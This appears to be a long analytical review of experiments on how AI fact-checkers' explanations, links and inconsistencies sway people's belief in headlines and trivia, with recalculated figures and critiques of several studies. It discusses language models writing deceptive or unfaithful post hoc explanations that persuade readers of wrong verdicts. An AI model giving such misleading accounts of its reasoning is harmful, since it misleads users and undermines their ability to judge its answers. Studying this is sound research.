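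In the 2024 preprint's trivia experiment, by contrast, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points and lowered belief in true trivia by about 1.4, much larger changes than for headlines. Adding explanations had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and don't need reasons to change their minds. Another possibility is that participants had little idea of the answer and accepted the one they were given.

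This affects how to interpret Si and colleagues' results, since the claims they tested were closer to trivia than to political news. If their participants behaved like the trivia group, they would have accepted many of the wrong verdicts even without an explanation. But GPT-3.5's explanations were longer than GPT-3's, so they may have contributed more to participants' acceptance of the verdicts.

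### Are wrong explanations more persuasive than right ones?

The title of Danry and colleagues' paper makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones, but their analysis compares the average size of the change, not how often beliefs changed. Deceptive explanations moved beliefs 0.40 points more than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false ones. Both differences are statistically significant, but the researchers did not preregister this comparison, meaning they had not committed to it before collecting the data.

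They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. A simpler explanation is that people started out mostly right, so agreeing with a correct verdict meant moving a little further in the direction they already leaned, while agreeing with a wrong one meant crossing to the other side of the scale. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move down by only one point but up by three.

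A rough test of this idea is to divide the average change by the distance from the estimated starting point (3.25 or 2.0) to the end of the scale.

| Verdict with explanation | Average change | Distance available | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False", correct | 0.39 | 1.0 | 39% |
| "False", wrong | 0.94 | 2.25 | 42% |
| "True", correct | 0.54 | 1.75 | 31% |
| "True", wrong | 0.68 | 3.0 | 23% |

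On this measure, deceptive explanations lose most of their advantage. Explanations for "false" moved people about 40% of the available distance whether or not the verdict was correct. Explanations for "true" moved them less, and least when the verdict was wrong. The effect seems to depend on which verdict the explanation supported, perhaps because it is easier to make people doubt a headline than believe it.

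Wrong verdicts also changed belief more than correct ones in the groups that saw only verdicts, where more persuasive explanations could not be the reason. Assuming that these groups started from the same averages, a wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 0.64 points, while a correct one raised it by 0.37. For false headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.39 points and a correct one lowered it by 0.32.

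This test assumes that people change their ratings in proportion to the room left on the scale, and it uses averages even though individuals' first ratings varied widely. A better test would include only people whose first rating was close to 3, since they could move about equally far in either direction. Danry and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could run this test. Until then, their experiment is good evidence that explanations make wrong verdicts more persuasive, but it does little to show that explanations help wrong verdicts more than correct ones.

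### Explanations that don't support their verdicts

Danry and colleagues also looked at whether people respond to the logic of an explanation. They call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be correct whenever the explanation is true. A valid explanation can still be fabricated, like GPT-3's claim that Biden had never visited troops in Poland. An invalid explanation would not establish the verdict even if it were true, like the remark about Biden running out of places to hide.

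Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less effective when they were invalid (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a coherent argument to believe something false, while almost any objection will make them doubt something true. They recommend teaching people to spot bad arguments.

The paper and its publicity differ on how strong this limit is. In the paper, the researchers report no effect of invalid explanations about false headlines. MIT Media Lab's summary for general readers, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), calls the influence of invalid explanations weaker. According to the regression table, feedback with the wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.92 points when the explanation was valid and by 0.57 when it was invalid.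 Both figures include the effect of the verdict itself, which was 0.71 without an explanation. An invalid explanation may therefore have added nothing to the verdict's effect, but it did not cancel that effect.

There are good reasons to doubt the result. Each false headline had only one deceptive explanation, so any difference between valid and invalid explanations could also be a difference between headlines. Only four of the explanations were valid, and seven were invalid. One headline with an invalid explanation was about former vice president Dick Cheney being hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which most people would find hard to believe whatever the explanation.

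The sample is also unclear. The researchers write that they limited this analysis to ratings with explanations, but the table lists 11,780 observations, the total for all participants. If the table is right, the estimated effect of explanations includes ratings from people who never saw one.

Even the classification is debatable. The researchers judged an explanation to be valid for the false headline that Elon Musk had offered to buy and then delete Facebook. The explanation states only that he had offered to buy Facebook, which doesn't imply that he would delete it.

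An additional analysis in the 2024 preprint gives some support to the general idea. The researchers had GPT-4 split the deceptive explanations into separate statements and estimate how likely the public would be to think each one supported the verdict. Explanations with higher scores moved beliefs further in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines. GPT-4's estimates of how true the statements would seem were not significantly related to belief. This suggests how well a statement seems to support the verdict may matter more than how true it seems, but the scores are GPT-4's estimates of readers' judgments, and the researchers devised the analysis after seeing the data.

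The same analysis found that deceptive explanations of true headlines were less effective when they were longer. Each extra word was associated with a 0.03-point increase in belief, so ten more words would cancel the average effect of an explanation. The researchers suggest that long explanations may make people realise the headline is true. There were only 17 such explanations, so GPT-3 may also have happened to write more about the headlines that were hardest to discredit.

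### Trust, reflection and confidence in one's own knowledge

After the ratings, participants answered six questions about how much they trusted the AI. Danry and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more followed its wrong verdicts more closely. Adding up their coefficients, an increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with 0.32 points more belief in false headlines when the verdict was "true", and 0.13 points less belief in true headlines when it was "false". But trust did not significantly change the added effect of the explanations, so people who distrusted the AI were apparently about as susceptible to its explanations as people who trusted it.

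Readers who distrust an AI fact-checker can still judge its explanations on their content, much as people sometimes accept a good point from someone they dislike. If so, warning people not to trust the fact-checker may make them less responsive to its verdicts without protecting them from its arguments. The evidence for this is limited because the researchers measured trust at the end, when people who had changed many of their answers may have reported more trust in order to be consistent.

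The participants also took a cognitive reflection test of three problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In earlier research, people who did well on such tests were better at identifying false news. In this study, test scores made no significant difference to the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest that an AI's judgement may override people's own reflection. However, three problems give only a rough measure, and the results are too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit.

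When a headline was false and the AI gave a deceptive explanation, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic were slightly more likely than others to believe the headline. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. They asked about knowledge after asking about belief, so a convincing explanation may also have made people feel they knew more.

### True and untrue explanations, all of them unfaithful

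Danry and colleagues' experiment is a particularly clear case of post hoc rationalisation. The researchers wrote "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and GPT-3 wrote the rest. GPT-3 had not judged the headline, so its explanation could not describe how it had reached a verdict. A faithful explanation would have been that the researchers had assigned the verdict.

Neither the honest nor the deceptive explanations were faithful, although the honest ones were supposed to consist of true statements and the deceptive ones of untrue statements. Comparing them therefore shows what happens when the verdict and the truth of the explanation change together while faithfulness stays the same.

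People were more likely to believe a wrong verdict when it came with an unfaithful explanation than when it appeared alone, and perhaps the same was true of correct verdicts. But no group saw faithful explanations, so we can't tell whether the lack of faithfulness mattered. Older psychological research found that even empty reasons can make people more compliant, so almost any relevant-sounding text might have had some effect.

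Participants could not have noticed from the texts alone that the explanations were unfaithful, but they could notice untrue or irrelevant statements, and the results on logical validity suggest that they sometimes did.

### ChatGPT's own fact-checks of headlines

A deployed fact-checker produces its own verdicts, some of them wrong, and has no researchers selecting its best explanations. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 real headlines about US politics, half true and half false, was likely to be true. They then showed its answers to participants without selecting or editing them.

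The 2,159 participants, a sample matched to the US population, either judged whether each headline was accurate or said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some always saw ChatGPT's answer below the headline, and some could click a button to see it. A fourth group saw fact-checks written by a person. The researchers collected the data on ChatGPT in March 2023, so the results describe a model that is now more than three years old.

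ChatGPT was much more accurate on false headlines than on true ones. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. But it called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true, called 4 false, and gave uncertain verdicts on 13. DeVerna and colleagues think the true headlines may have been too recent to be in its training data. They call this the "breaking news problem".

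The study measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Seeing ChatGPT's answers lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Having the option to see them made almost no difference. Discernment in what people were willing to share didn't improve either.

Some individual verdicts did change people's beliefs. Belief fell by 12.75 points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false and rose by 9.12 points for the two false headlines it was unsure about. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two changes account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost. They come from an exploratory analysis of six headlines, so their exact size may not generalise. ChatGPT correctly called 18 headlines false, but this did not significantly reduce belief in them.

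When people could choose whether to open the fact-checks, they did so for slightly more than half of the headlines. They believed false headlines much more often when they had opened the fact-check than when they had not, even when it correctly labeled the headline false. This doesn't show that the fact-checks caused the belief, because people may have opened them mostly for headlines they already found convincing and then ignored the verdict.

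The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, but the comparison doesn't show that people write better explanations than ChatGPT. The human fact-checks began with a clear, correct verdict for every headline and commented on whether the publisher was trustworthy. Most of the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, about which ChatGPT had rarely given a definite answer. The researchers also added this group of participants a year later, at reviewers' request, and didn't tell them who or what had written the fact-checks.

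Every participant who saw a ChatGPT verdict also saw the text around it, so the 12.75-point fall could have come from the word "false", from the reasons, or from both. Danry and colleagues' results suggest that the verdict accounts for much of the fall, but their study used a different model and different headlines.

DeVerna and colleagues' study also can't show whether unfaithfulness played a part. ChatGPT produced these verdicts itself, so its explanations could have been faithful, but the researchers did not test this. The unsure answers are perhaps the most likely to be faithful, because they often stated that ChatGPT had no information about the event, which may well be why it was unsure. Yet those answers were associated with increased belief in false headlines. Some people may have taken "it is possible" as encouragement to believe the headline. If so, a faithful explanation that a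 model lacks information can mislead readers too.

Newer models can write far more persuasively than GPT-3 or ChatGPT 3.5. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models from 2025 and 2026 changed people's political attitudes in written conversations more than elite debaters did. But the models lost their advantage over specially coached debaters when the models had to write at human speed and keep their messages to about 50 words. Most of GPT-3's explanations were shorter than that, so newer models may have little room to use this advantage in a fact-checker's brief explanations.

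## Explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a chatbot's answers

Many chatbots now link to sources beneath their answers, which in principle lets readers check an answer instead of judging it by its explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations and links each affect people's willingness to accept a chatbot's answers. They used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2024, so the results are now about two years old.

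Their participants answered factual questions rather than judging published claims, but the two tasks are similar. "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" is easy to rephrase as a claim, and the chatbot's "yes" or "no" then serves as the verdict. As with Si and colleagues' Wikipedia claims, participants had little reason to want either answer to be true.

### Sixteen people thinking aloud

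Kim and colleagues first watched over video calls in June 2024 as 16 people used ChatGPT. Each person worked on three questions, one of them mathematical, while saying what they were thinking. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in nine of them. They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

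The participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Only 3 of the 47 final answers changed, all for the better, while confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

In the sessions, explanations, sources and inconsistencies appeared to affect how much people relied on ChatGPT. In one inconsistent answer, ChatGPT told a user that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted twice. In 11 cases, people answered correctly even though ChatGPT had made an error, and in seven of those they had checked sources. These numbers are too small to establish anything, but they gave the researchers ideas to test.

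### How the researchers built the answers

The preregistered experiment followed in August 2024, with 308 US adults from Prolific. Each person answered eight questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot. The researchers told participants that Theta used technology similar to ChatGPT's and could be wrong, but not that half of its answers were wrong. They measured reliance by whether a participant's final answer matched Theta's, and did not collect an answer beforehand.

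The 12 questions came from two *National Geographic Kids* books of surprising facts. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants answered correctly.

For each question, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o why the correct answer was correct, then asked it why the wrong answer was correct. They removed the supporting text to make versions without an explanation. To get sources, they sent the same prompts to Perplexity, an AI search engine, and randomly chose three of the links it returned. The responses about Brazil looked like this in outline:

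| Part of the response | Correct version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | No | Yes |
| Explanation | Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 440 million, so Brazil's share is roughly 48%. | Brazil has over 213 million people, "a significant majority" of the continent's 430 million or so. |
| Sources | The CIA World Factbook and two statistics sites | Two statistics sites and Wikipedia |

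Each participant saw all eight combinations of correct or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources, so these three features varied independently. Inconsistency did not. The researchers found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, including the one about Brazil, and in none of those for correct answers. The experiment therefore isolated the effects of explanations and sources but not of inconsistencies, although a later review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), credits it with isolating all three.

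### Explanations raised reliance on both kinds of answer

The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| What people saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
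| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

People accepted 78% of wrong answers that came with no reasons or links. They accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. That choice produced the negative gaps, so the useful comparison is between rows.

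Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points for correct answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. With sources, it raised agreement by 6.5 points for correct answers and 8.7 points for wrong ones. The 4.6-point increase alone could be due to chance, but the average of the two increases for wrong answers, about 7 points, probably isn't, according to a rough calculation that treats the responses as independent.

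On these figures, explanations without sources would improve accuracy for any system that is right more than about 30% of the time. The break-even point for Danry and colleagues' headlines was about 69%, so neither figure applies to explanations in general. The difference probably comes from the choice of questions, since people here doubted the correct answers more to begin with, which left more doubt for explanations to remove.

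People also reported how confident they were in their answers, rated how well Theta had justified its answer, and could write a follow-up question. Each cell gives the result for correct answers first, then for wrong answers.

| What people saw | Confidence (1–7) | Quality of justification (1–7) | Wrote a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.55 / 4.92 | 2.58 / 2.81 | 71.4% / 65.3% |
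| Answer and explanation | 5.26 / 5.47 | 5.52 / 5.51 | 28.2% / 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 5.50 / 5.43 | 4.45 / 3.90 | 34.4% / 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 5.83 / 5.61 | 5.99 / 5.44 | 12.7% / 25.6% |

Sources helped people tell explanations for wrong answers from explanations for correct ones. Without sources, people thought the two were equally good and were equally unlikely to ask follow-up questions. With sources, they rated the justification of wrong answers lower and asked more questions about those answers.

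### Sources lowered reliance on wrong answers

When there was no explanation, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with correct ones by about 6. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

Fact-checkers usually give an explanation, so the bottom row of each table is more relevant to them. In that row, adding sources to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 5.9 points, which is just short of significant by the same rough calculation, and raised agreement with correct answers by 1.7 points. The explanations may have weakened the effect of the sources, but the experiment found no significant evidence of this.

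A designer might therefore consider leaving the explanation out. Kim and colleagues note that this could reduce accuracy when the system has much more knowledge than its users. Their figures imply that even a small advantage is enough. Showing the explanation with sources gives higher accuracy than showing sources alone once the system is correct about 57% of the time, although this estimate is rough.

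### Few people opened the sources

Participants opened at least one link in only 26% of the responses that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time. In the think-aloud sessions, where a researcher was watching, the rate was 64%.

Other studies have also found that people rarely check references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform, yet were mostly very satisfied with the answers. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask GPT-4 their own questions in March 2024. People checked the citations for just under 10% of the answers that had any, and the study counted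 holding the mouse over a citation number to see a web address as checking.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, opening a source was associated with better answers when Theta was wrong, though most were still incorrect. People were right 37.0% of the time when they opened a source, 24.2% when they left the sources unopened and 19.5% when there were none. If all these people would otherwise have done equally well, a little over half of the improvement from providing sources came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link. But people who open links are probably more careful, so this may overstate how much the links helped.

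The smaller improvement among people who opened no links could be chance, or they may have picked up clues from the web addresses, which were visible on the page. When Theta wrongly answered that the eye does not have more than a million moving parts, an address beneath its answer mentioned over two million working parts. When it wrongly answered that nobody can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, it linked to a scuba travel guide. Kim and colleagues did not test whether such clues helped.

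### The presence of a source and its content

A link may make an answer look well researched, but the linked source may also show that the answer is wrong. Both seem to have happened here. Sources made people more confident even when Theta was wrong, and some participants wrote that links made its answers more credible. Yet 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources.

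The content could help only because the sources were good. The researchers had checked that the links were real and relevant, and found that they tended to be accurate, though they couldn't verify every statement. Even so, one participant complained that none of the sources for an answer about gorillas mentioned gorillas. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

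Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US participants, using answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and inflation. Adding references raised trust in the answers, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, or broken or made up. But the effect was significant for only three of the nine questions.

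Ding and colleagues tested citations taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with these citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. This advantage disappeared among people who checked the random citations. They rated the answers 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. This fits the idea that a citation's content affects trust only when people check it, but people who already distrusted an answer were probably more likely to check.

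Both experiments measured trust, not reliance, and neither varied whether the answers were correct, so they can't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted because of a bad link. First impressions may also be short-lived. In an experiment with 5,151 people, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found that source and confidence labels slightly changed how people saw a chatbot, but the effect vanished once people learned whether its answer was right. Readers of a fact-check rarely learn whether it was right.

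Links in a fact-checker's answers therefore probably won't protect most readers, and links nobody has vetted could make matters worse. The fact-checker could instead show the relevant evidence on the page, so readers don't have to leave the site to read it.

### Seven in ten accepted an answer that contradicted itself

When Theta's answer was wrong, people agreed with it 83.3% of the time if the explanation was consistent and 69.7% if it contradicted itself. This difference is significant (p = 0.002). People also rated the inconsistent explanations as slightly worse justifications (5.13 compared with 5.59).

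Kim and colleagues also write that inconsistent explanations led to less over-reliance than no explanation, but the figures offer little support for this. When there was no explanation, people accepted about 73% of wrong answers, only 3.5 points more than when the explanation was inconsistent. A difference that small could easily be chance. A contradiction seems to cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation without making people much warier of the answer. Most participants still accepted a wrong answer that was at odds with the text in front of them, such as the claim that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people.

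Another reason for caution is that all the inconsistent explanations came from three questions, about Brazil, egg-laying mammals, and the water content of lungs and skin. If people were less inclined to accept the wrong answers to those questions anyway, inconsistency doesn't explain all of the difference. A better test would show the same explanations with and without the contradiction.

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but not which one. In these three cases the answer was wrong and the facts that contradicted it pointed to the right one, so a reader who noticed the contradiction could also work out the right answer. The same was true of the contradiction about the judge's burial place, which one of Si and colleagues' participants noticed in an explanation by GPT-3.5. But if the answer is right and a stray figure in the explanation is wrong, noticing the contradiction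 could lead a reader to reject a correct verdict. None of the explanations for correct answers counted as inconsistent, so the experiment couldn't measure this.

However, one of them came close. GPT-4o argued for "yes" on the question about the eye's million moving parts but conceded that each component "may not be a moving part per se". It seems harsh to count a reader who rejected that answer as under-reliant.

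Nine of the 12 wrong explanations contained no contradictions that could alert readers. For example, GPT-4o supported the false statement that gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans by giving figures of 1,000 to 2,000 for humans and 3,000 to 4,000 for gorillas. These figures fit the answer, so a reader would have to look them up to find the problem. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight inconsistencies. For these materials, it would flag at most a quarter of the wrong explanations, and readers might take the lack of a warning on the rest as a sign that they were sound.

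### Useful links that played no part in the answer

Kim and colleagues didn't measure the effect of faithfulness, and don't claim to have done so. They chose the answers that GPT-4o had to explain, so all of its explanations were post hoc rationalisations, like GPT-3's for the headlines. The contradiction about Brazil may have arisen because GPT-4o had to justify "yes" with figures that supported "no". But a reader would see the same text if GPT-4o had chosen "yes" itself and got the arithmetic wrong.

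In the think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants believed that ChatGPT's responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers, two of them because of the citations. One said that a citation implied that the information had come from that source. Theta's links would have misled that participant, because they came from Perplexity and were not used to produce GPT-4o's explanations. The links still helped people reject wrong answers, because people can check whether Brazil has two thirds of the continent's population against any accurate population table, even one the chatbot never used.

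## Evidence shown beside the explanation

Few people follow a link away from a chatbot's answer to check it, so Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same page. They recruited 208 people through Prolific and showed each of them eight real claims from fact-checking websites, with verdicts by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, four correct and four wrong. The experiment appeared in January 2026 but used a model from 2024, and newer models may explain their verdicts differently.

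All participants saw the claim, the verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show short evidence documents. One group also saw a verdict explanation, which gave reasons for the verdict. A second group saw an uncertainty explanation, which gave reasons for the certainty score. The third group saw no reasons, only a sentence repeating the verdict and score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

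### Similar decisions with and without an explanation

| Type of explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues had expected uncertainty explanations to reduce over-reliance by drawing attention to inconsistencies, but found no clear sign that they did. They conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have access to the evidence.

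The experiment could have missed a modest effect, though. People used wrong verdicts 4 points more often with verdict explanations than with none. A rough calculation that treats all judgements as independent gives a range of −4 to +12 points for the true difference. The increase of about 7 points that Kim and colleagues found for GPT-4o's explanations is well within that range.

The experiment also cannot show that the evidence protected anyone, because every group had it. Testing that would require more groups that received the same verdicts and explanations without the documents.

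Participants found the explanations more helpful for judging how reliable the system was than the sentence that only repeated the verdict and score, but they made much the same decisions whichever they saw. They rated verdict explanations 3.88 out of 5 for helpfulness and uncertainty explanations 3.80, compared with 3.32 for the sentence.

### What the task encouraged

Warren and colleagues piloted the task with five people who thought aloud. The first three had to say whether each claim was true or false, and they often read the evidence and ignored the verdict and explanation. The researchers therefore changed the task to ask whether people would use the verdict. They also limited each claim to five minutes, after which the evidence and explanation disappeared.

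These changes made people focus more on the AI, as intended, so the experiment can't show how much notice people would take of an explanation if they only wanted to know whether a claim was true. With two short documents in front of them, they might not need the fact-checker.

Participants could choose to do more research without actually having to do any. Someone who chose this for a correct verdict may have been careful, so not all refusals to accept a correct verdict are under-reliance. The option also let people who were unsure about a wrong verdict avoid deciding. They might have accepted more wrong verdicts if they'd had to choose between "true" and "false".

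The certainty score also affected decisions. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with a score above 50% and 46.5% of the others, although the scores did not indicate which verdicts were correct. The researchers had deliberately balanced the scores, which averaged 52% for correct verdicts and 57% for wrong ones.

The instructions described the score as the system's confidence that its verdict was correct. But two of the claims had scores of 29% and 31%, which must be on a different scale, because Qwen chose between three labels ("true", "false" and "not enough information") and the most likely of three labels always has a probability of at least a third. A participant who took these scores literally would have had good reason to reject the verdicts without reading further.

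### Evidence that often contained the answer

The evidence was also easier to use than evidence usually is. In at least four of the eight cases, a document stated a conclusion about the claim, apparently because it came from a published fact-check. For example, Qwen called it false that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, but one of the documents concludes that it is "fair to say" this. A reader who opened that document only had to notice that it contradicted the verdict. A new rumour has no published fact-check yet, so a reader would have to draw the conclusion from the evidence.

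Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names to avoid the effects of familiarity and bias, and told participants to assume that all the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants complained about the missing names, and some tried to guess the sources from the writing style or the use of statistics. One wrote that they would usually side with the verdict if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing in the documents showed whether the sources were respectable.

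In one case, the text revealed the source, since both documents about microplastics in tea bags promote brands of plastic-free tea. A careful reader might discount what a tea company writes about its competitors' tea bags, but the instructions discouraged this. Professional fact-checkers spend much of their effort judging sources, so the experiment leaves out a part of the job that showing evidence may not make any easier.

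For two of the four wrong verdicts, readers could also find the refutation in the verdict explanation itself. Qwen labelled as true the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain who didn't wear a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 football tournament, but its explanation quotes a statement that he was "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". The explanation for Lagan Valley likewise quotes the finding that the claim is backed by evidence.

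Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations focused on the evidence make flawed arguments easier to notice. These two examples support that idea, but a more capable model might not quote the sentence that refutes its argument. The researchers warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, especially when the documents are longer or more complex.

### Opening the evidence and trusting the system

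Participants opened the evidence far more often than Kim and colleagues' participants followed links. Across all groups, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations reduced this share from 83% among people without an explanation to 57% among those with verdict explanations and 55% among those with uncertainty explanations.

The groups that opened less evidence still made about equally good decisions, probably because the explanations quoted the documents at length and people could read the important sentences without opening anything. But people can rely on the quotations only if they are accurate and fairly chosen. The uncertainty explanation for a claim about gun control misquoted the claim's figure of 82% of gun owners as 18%, an error readers would notice only by comparing the explanation with the claim.

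People who trusted the system less used the evidence more (r = −0.29), while people who trusted it more used the explanations more (r = 0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations are small, and trust could have affected what people used or the reverse. The researchers measured trust at the end, when anyone who had read the evidence would probably have found some of the wrong verdicts.

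The paper also gives conflicting figures for how trust relates to using the verdicts. Across all participants, people with more trust used the verdicts more (r = 0.43). Within each group, however, the reported correlations are negative (−0.35 with uncertainty explanations, −0.17 with verdict explanations and −0.35 with no explanation).

These figures can't all be right. Correlations that are negative within every group can be positive overall only if the groups have very different averages, and these groups had similar ones. Their average trust ranged from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used between 52% and 58% of the verdicts.

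The three negative figures average −0.29, the same as the correlation between trust and using the evidence. They may therefore belong to that comparison, in which case they wouldn't contradict the positive correlation. But the positive correlation combines correct and wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show whether people who trusted the system used its verdicts sensibly.

### How CLUE looks for the sources of uncertainty

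Both kinds of explanation supposedly identified the parts of the evidence with the most impact. For the verdict explanations, the only basis for this is a prompt instructing Qwen to list the three most influential pairs of passages, so Qwen could list any pairs that seemed to fit.

For the uncertainty explanations, the researchers used a method called CLUE, which takes the passages from measurements inside the model. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, describe how it works:

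1. The model assigns a probability p to each of three labels, for example "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". CLUE calculates the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p. The entropy is zero if the model is certain of one label, and reaches its maximum of about 1.1 if all three are equally likely.
2. CLUE selects the attention head in the model's last layer that matters most for the answer. An attention head is a component that determines how strongly the model draws on one word when it processes another. CLUE uses these strengths to find groups of words that link the claim with a document, or one document with another. Neighbouring words in a group form a passage.
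3. Another model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each linked pair of passages "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated".
4. The three most strongly linked pairs go into a prompt, which asks the original model for a verdict and an explanation of how each pair affected its certainty.

The first two steps use information from inside the model. But GPT-4o's labels describe how the passages relate to each other, not how they affected the model. The model also writes the final text in response to a prompt, so it could receive the right passages and still describe their effect wrongly.

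### How faithful the explanations were

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured how much the entropy changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. If explanations are faithful to the model's uncertainty, they should mention words that caused large changes in entropy more often than words that caused small ones. The score is the correlation between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentions the word.

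With ordinary prompting, Qwen2.5-14B scored −0.080 on the dataset that supplied Warren and colleagues' claims, which means its explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that didn't matter than words that did. CLUE raised the score to 0.089, and a version that also steers the model's attention towards the selected passages raised it to 0.102. The pattern was the same for two other models and a second dataset, with negative scores for ordinary prompting in every case.

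CLUE's explanations are thus more faithful than prompted ones, but not very faithful. By Sun and colleagues' conversion, a score of 0.1 means that an explanation mentions influential words about 10 percentage points more often than uninfluential ones. Both CLUE's explanations and the prompted ones concern the model's uncertainty rather than its verdict, so none of these scores measures how faithful Warren and colleagues' verdict explanations are.

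The model also often left out the passages it was given. For the same model and dataset, explanations from the version without steering mentioned only 20% of the supplied pairs, by an automatic count. When an explanation left out the selected passages, Warren and colleagues added them by hand. Participants therefore read explanations closer to CLUE's intended output than to its actual output.

The eight uncertainty explanations give another reason for doubt. Each lists three points and marks each point as raising or lowering the system's certainty. If these points explained the certainty score, low-scoring verdicts should have more points marked as lowering certainty. In a count of the published texts, the shares were almost the same, at 7 of 12 points for low-scoring verdicts and 8 of 12 for high-scoring ones. The verdict on Lagan Valley had the highest score, 78%, although all three of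 its points were marked as lowering certainty.

This count ignores how much each point mattered and covers only eight claims, but it separates correct verdicts from wrong ones quite well. Only 4 of the 12 points for correct verdicts lowered certainty, compared with 11 of the 12 for wrong verdicts. A reader who used a verdict only if most of its points raised certainty would have used two of the four correct verdicts and none of the four wrong ones. That gap of 50 percentage points is better than the participants' gap of 39.

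So these explanations appear to describe the certainty score poorly, but they contain useful clues about whether the verdict is correct. Comparing passages can reveal that the evidence contradicts a verdict, even if the contradiction didn't affect the model's output.

Participants may have missed the clues because the texts were hard to follow. For a claim about windmills, for example, one point is that "expended to" in the evidence aligns with "invested in building" in the claim, which makes it less certain that the claim is false. One participant found some explanations "very contradictory" and confusing.

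Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, two from versions of CLUE and one prompted. They report that people put CLUE's explanations first about twice as often as the prompted ones, which is what random rankings would give. For overall quality, one of CLUE's explanations came first 67.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% by chance. People showed a slightly clearer preference for CLUE on helpfulness (73%) and lack of redundancy (76%).

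In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, Sun (2026) warns that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence in a model's output. Warren and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens, because its two kinds of explanation probably differed only slightly in faithfulness, and they also differed in subject, wording and readability.

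### When the explanation replaces the evidence
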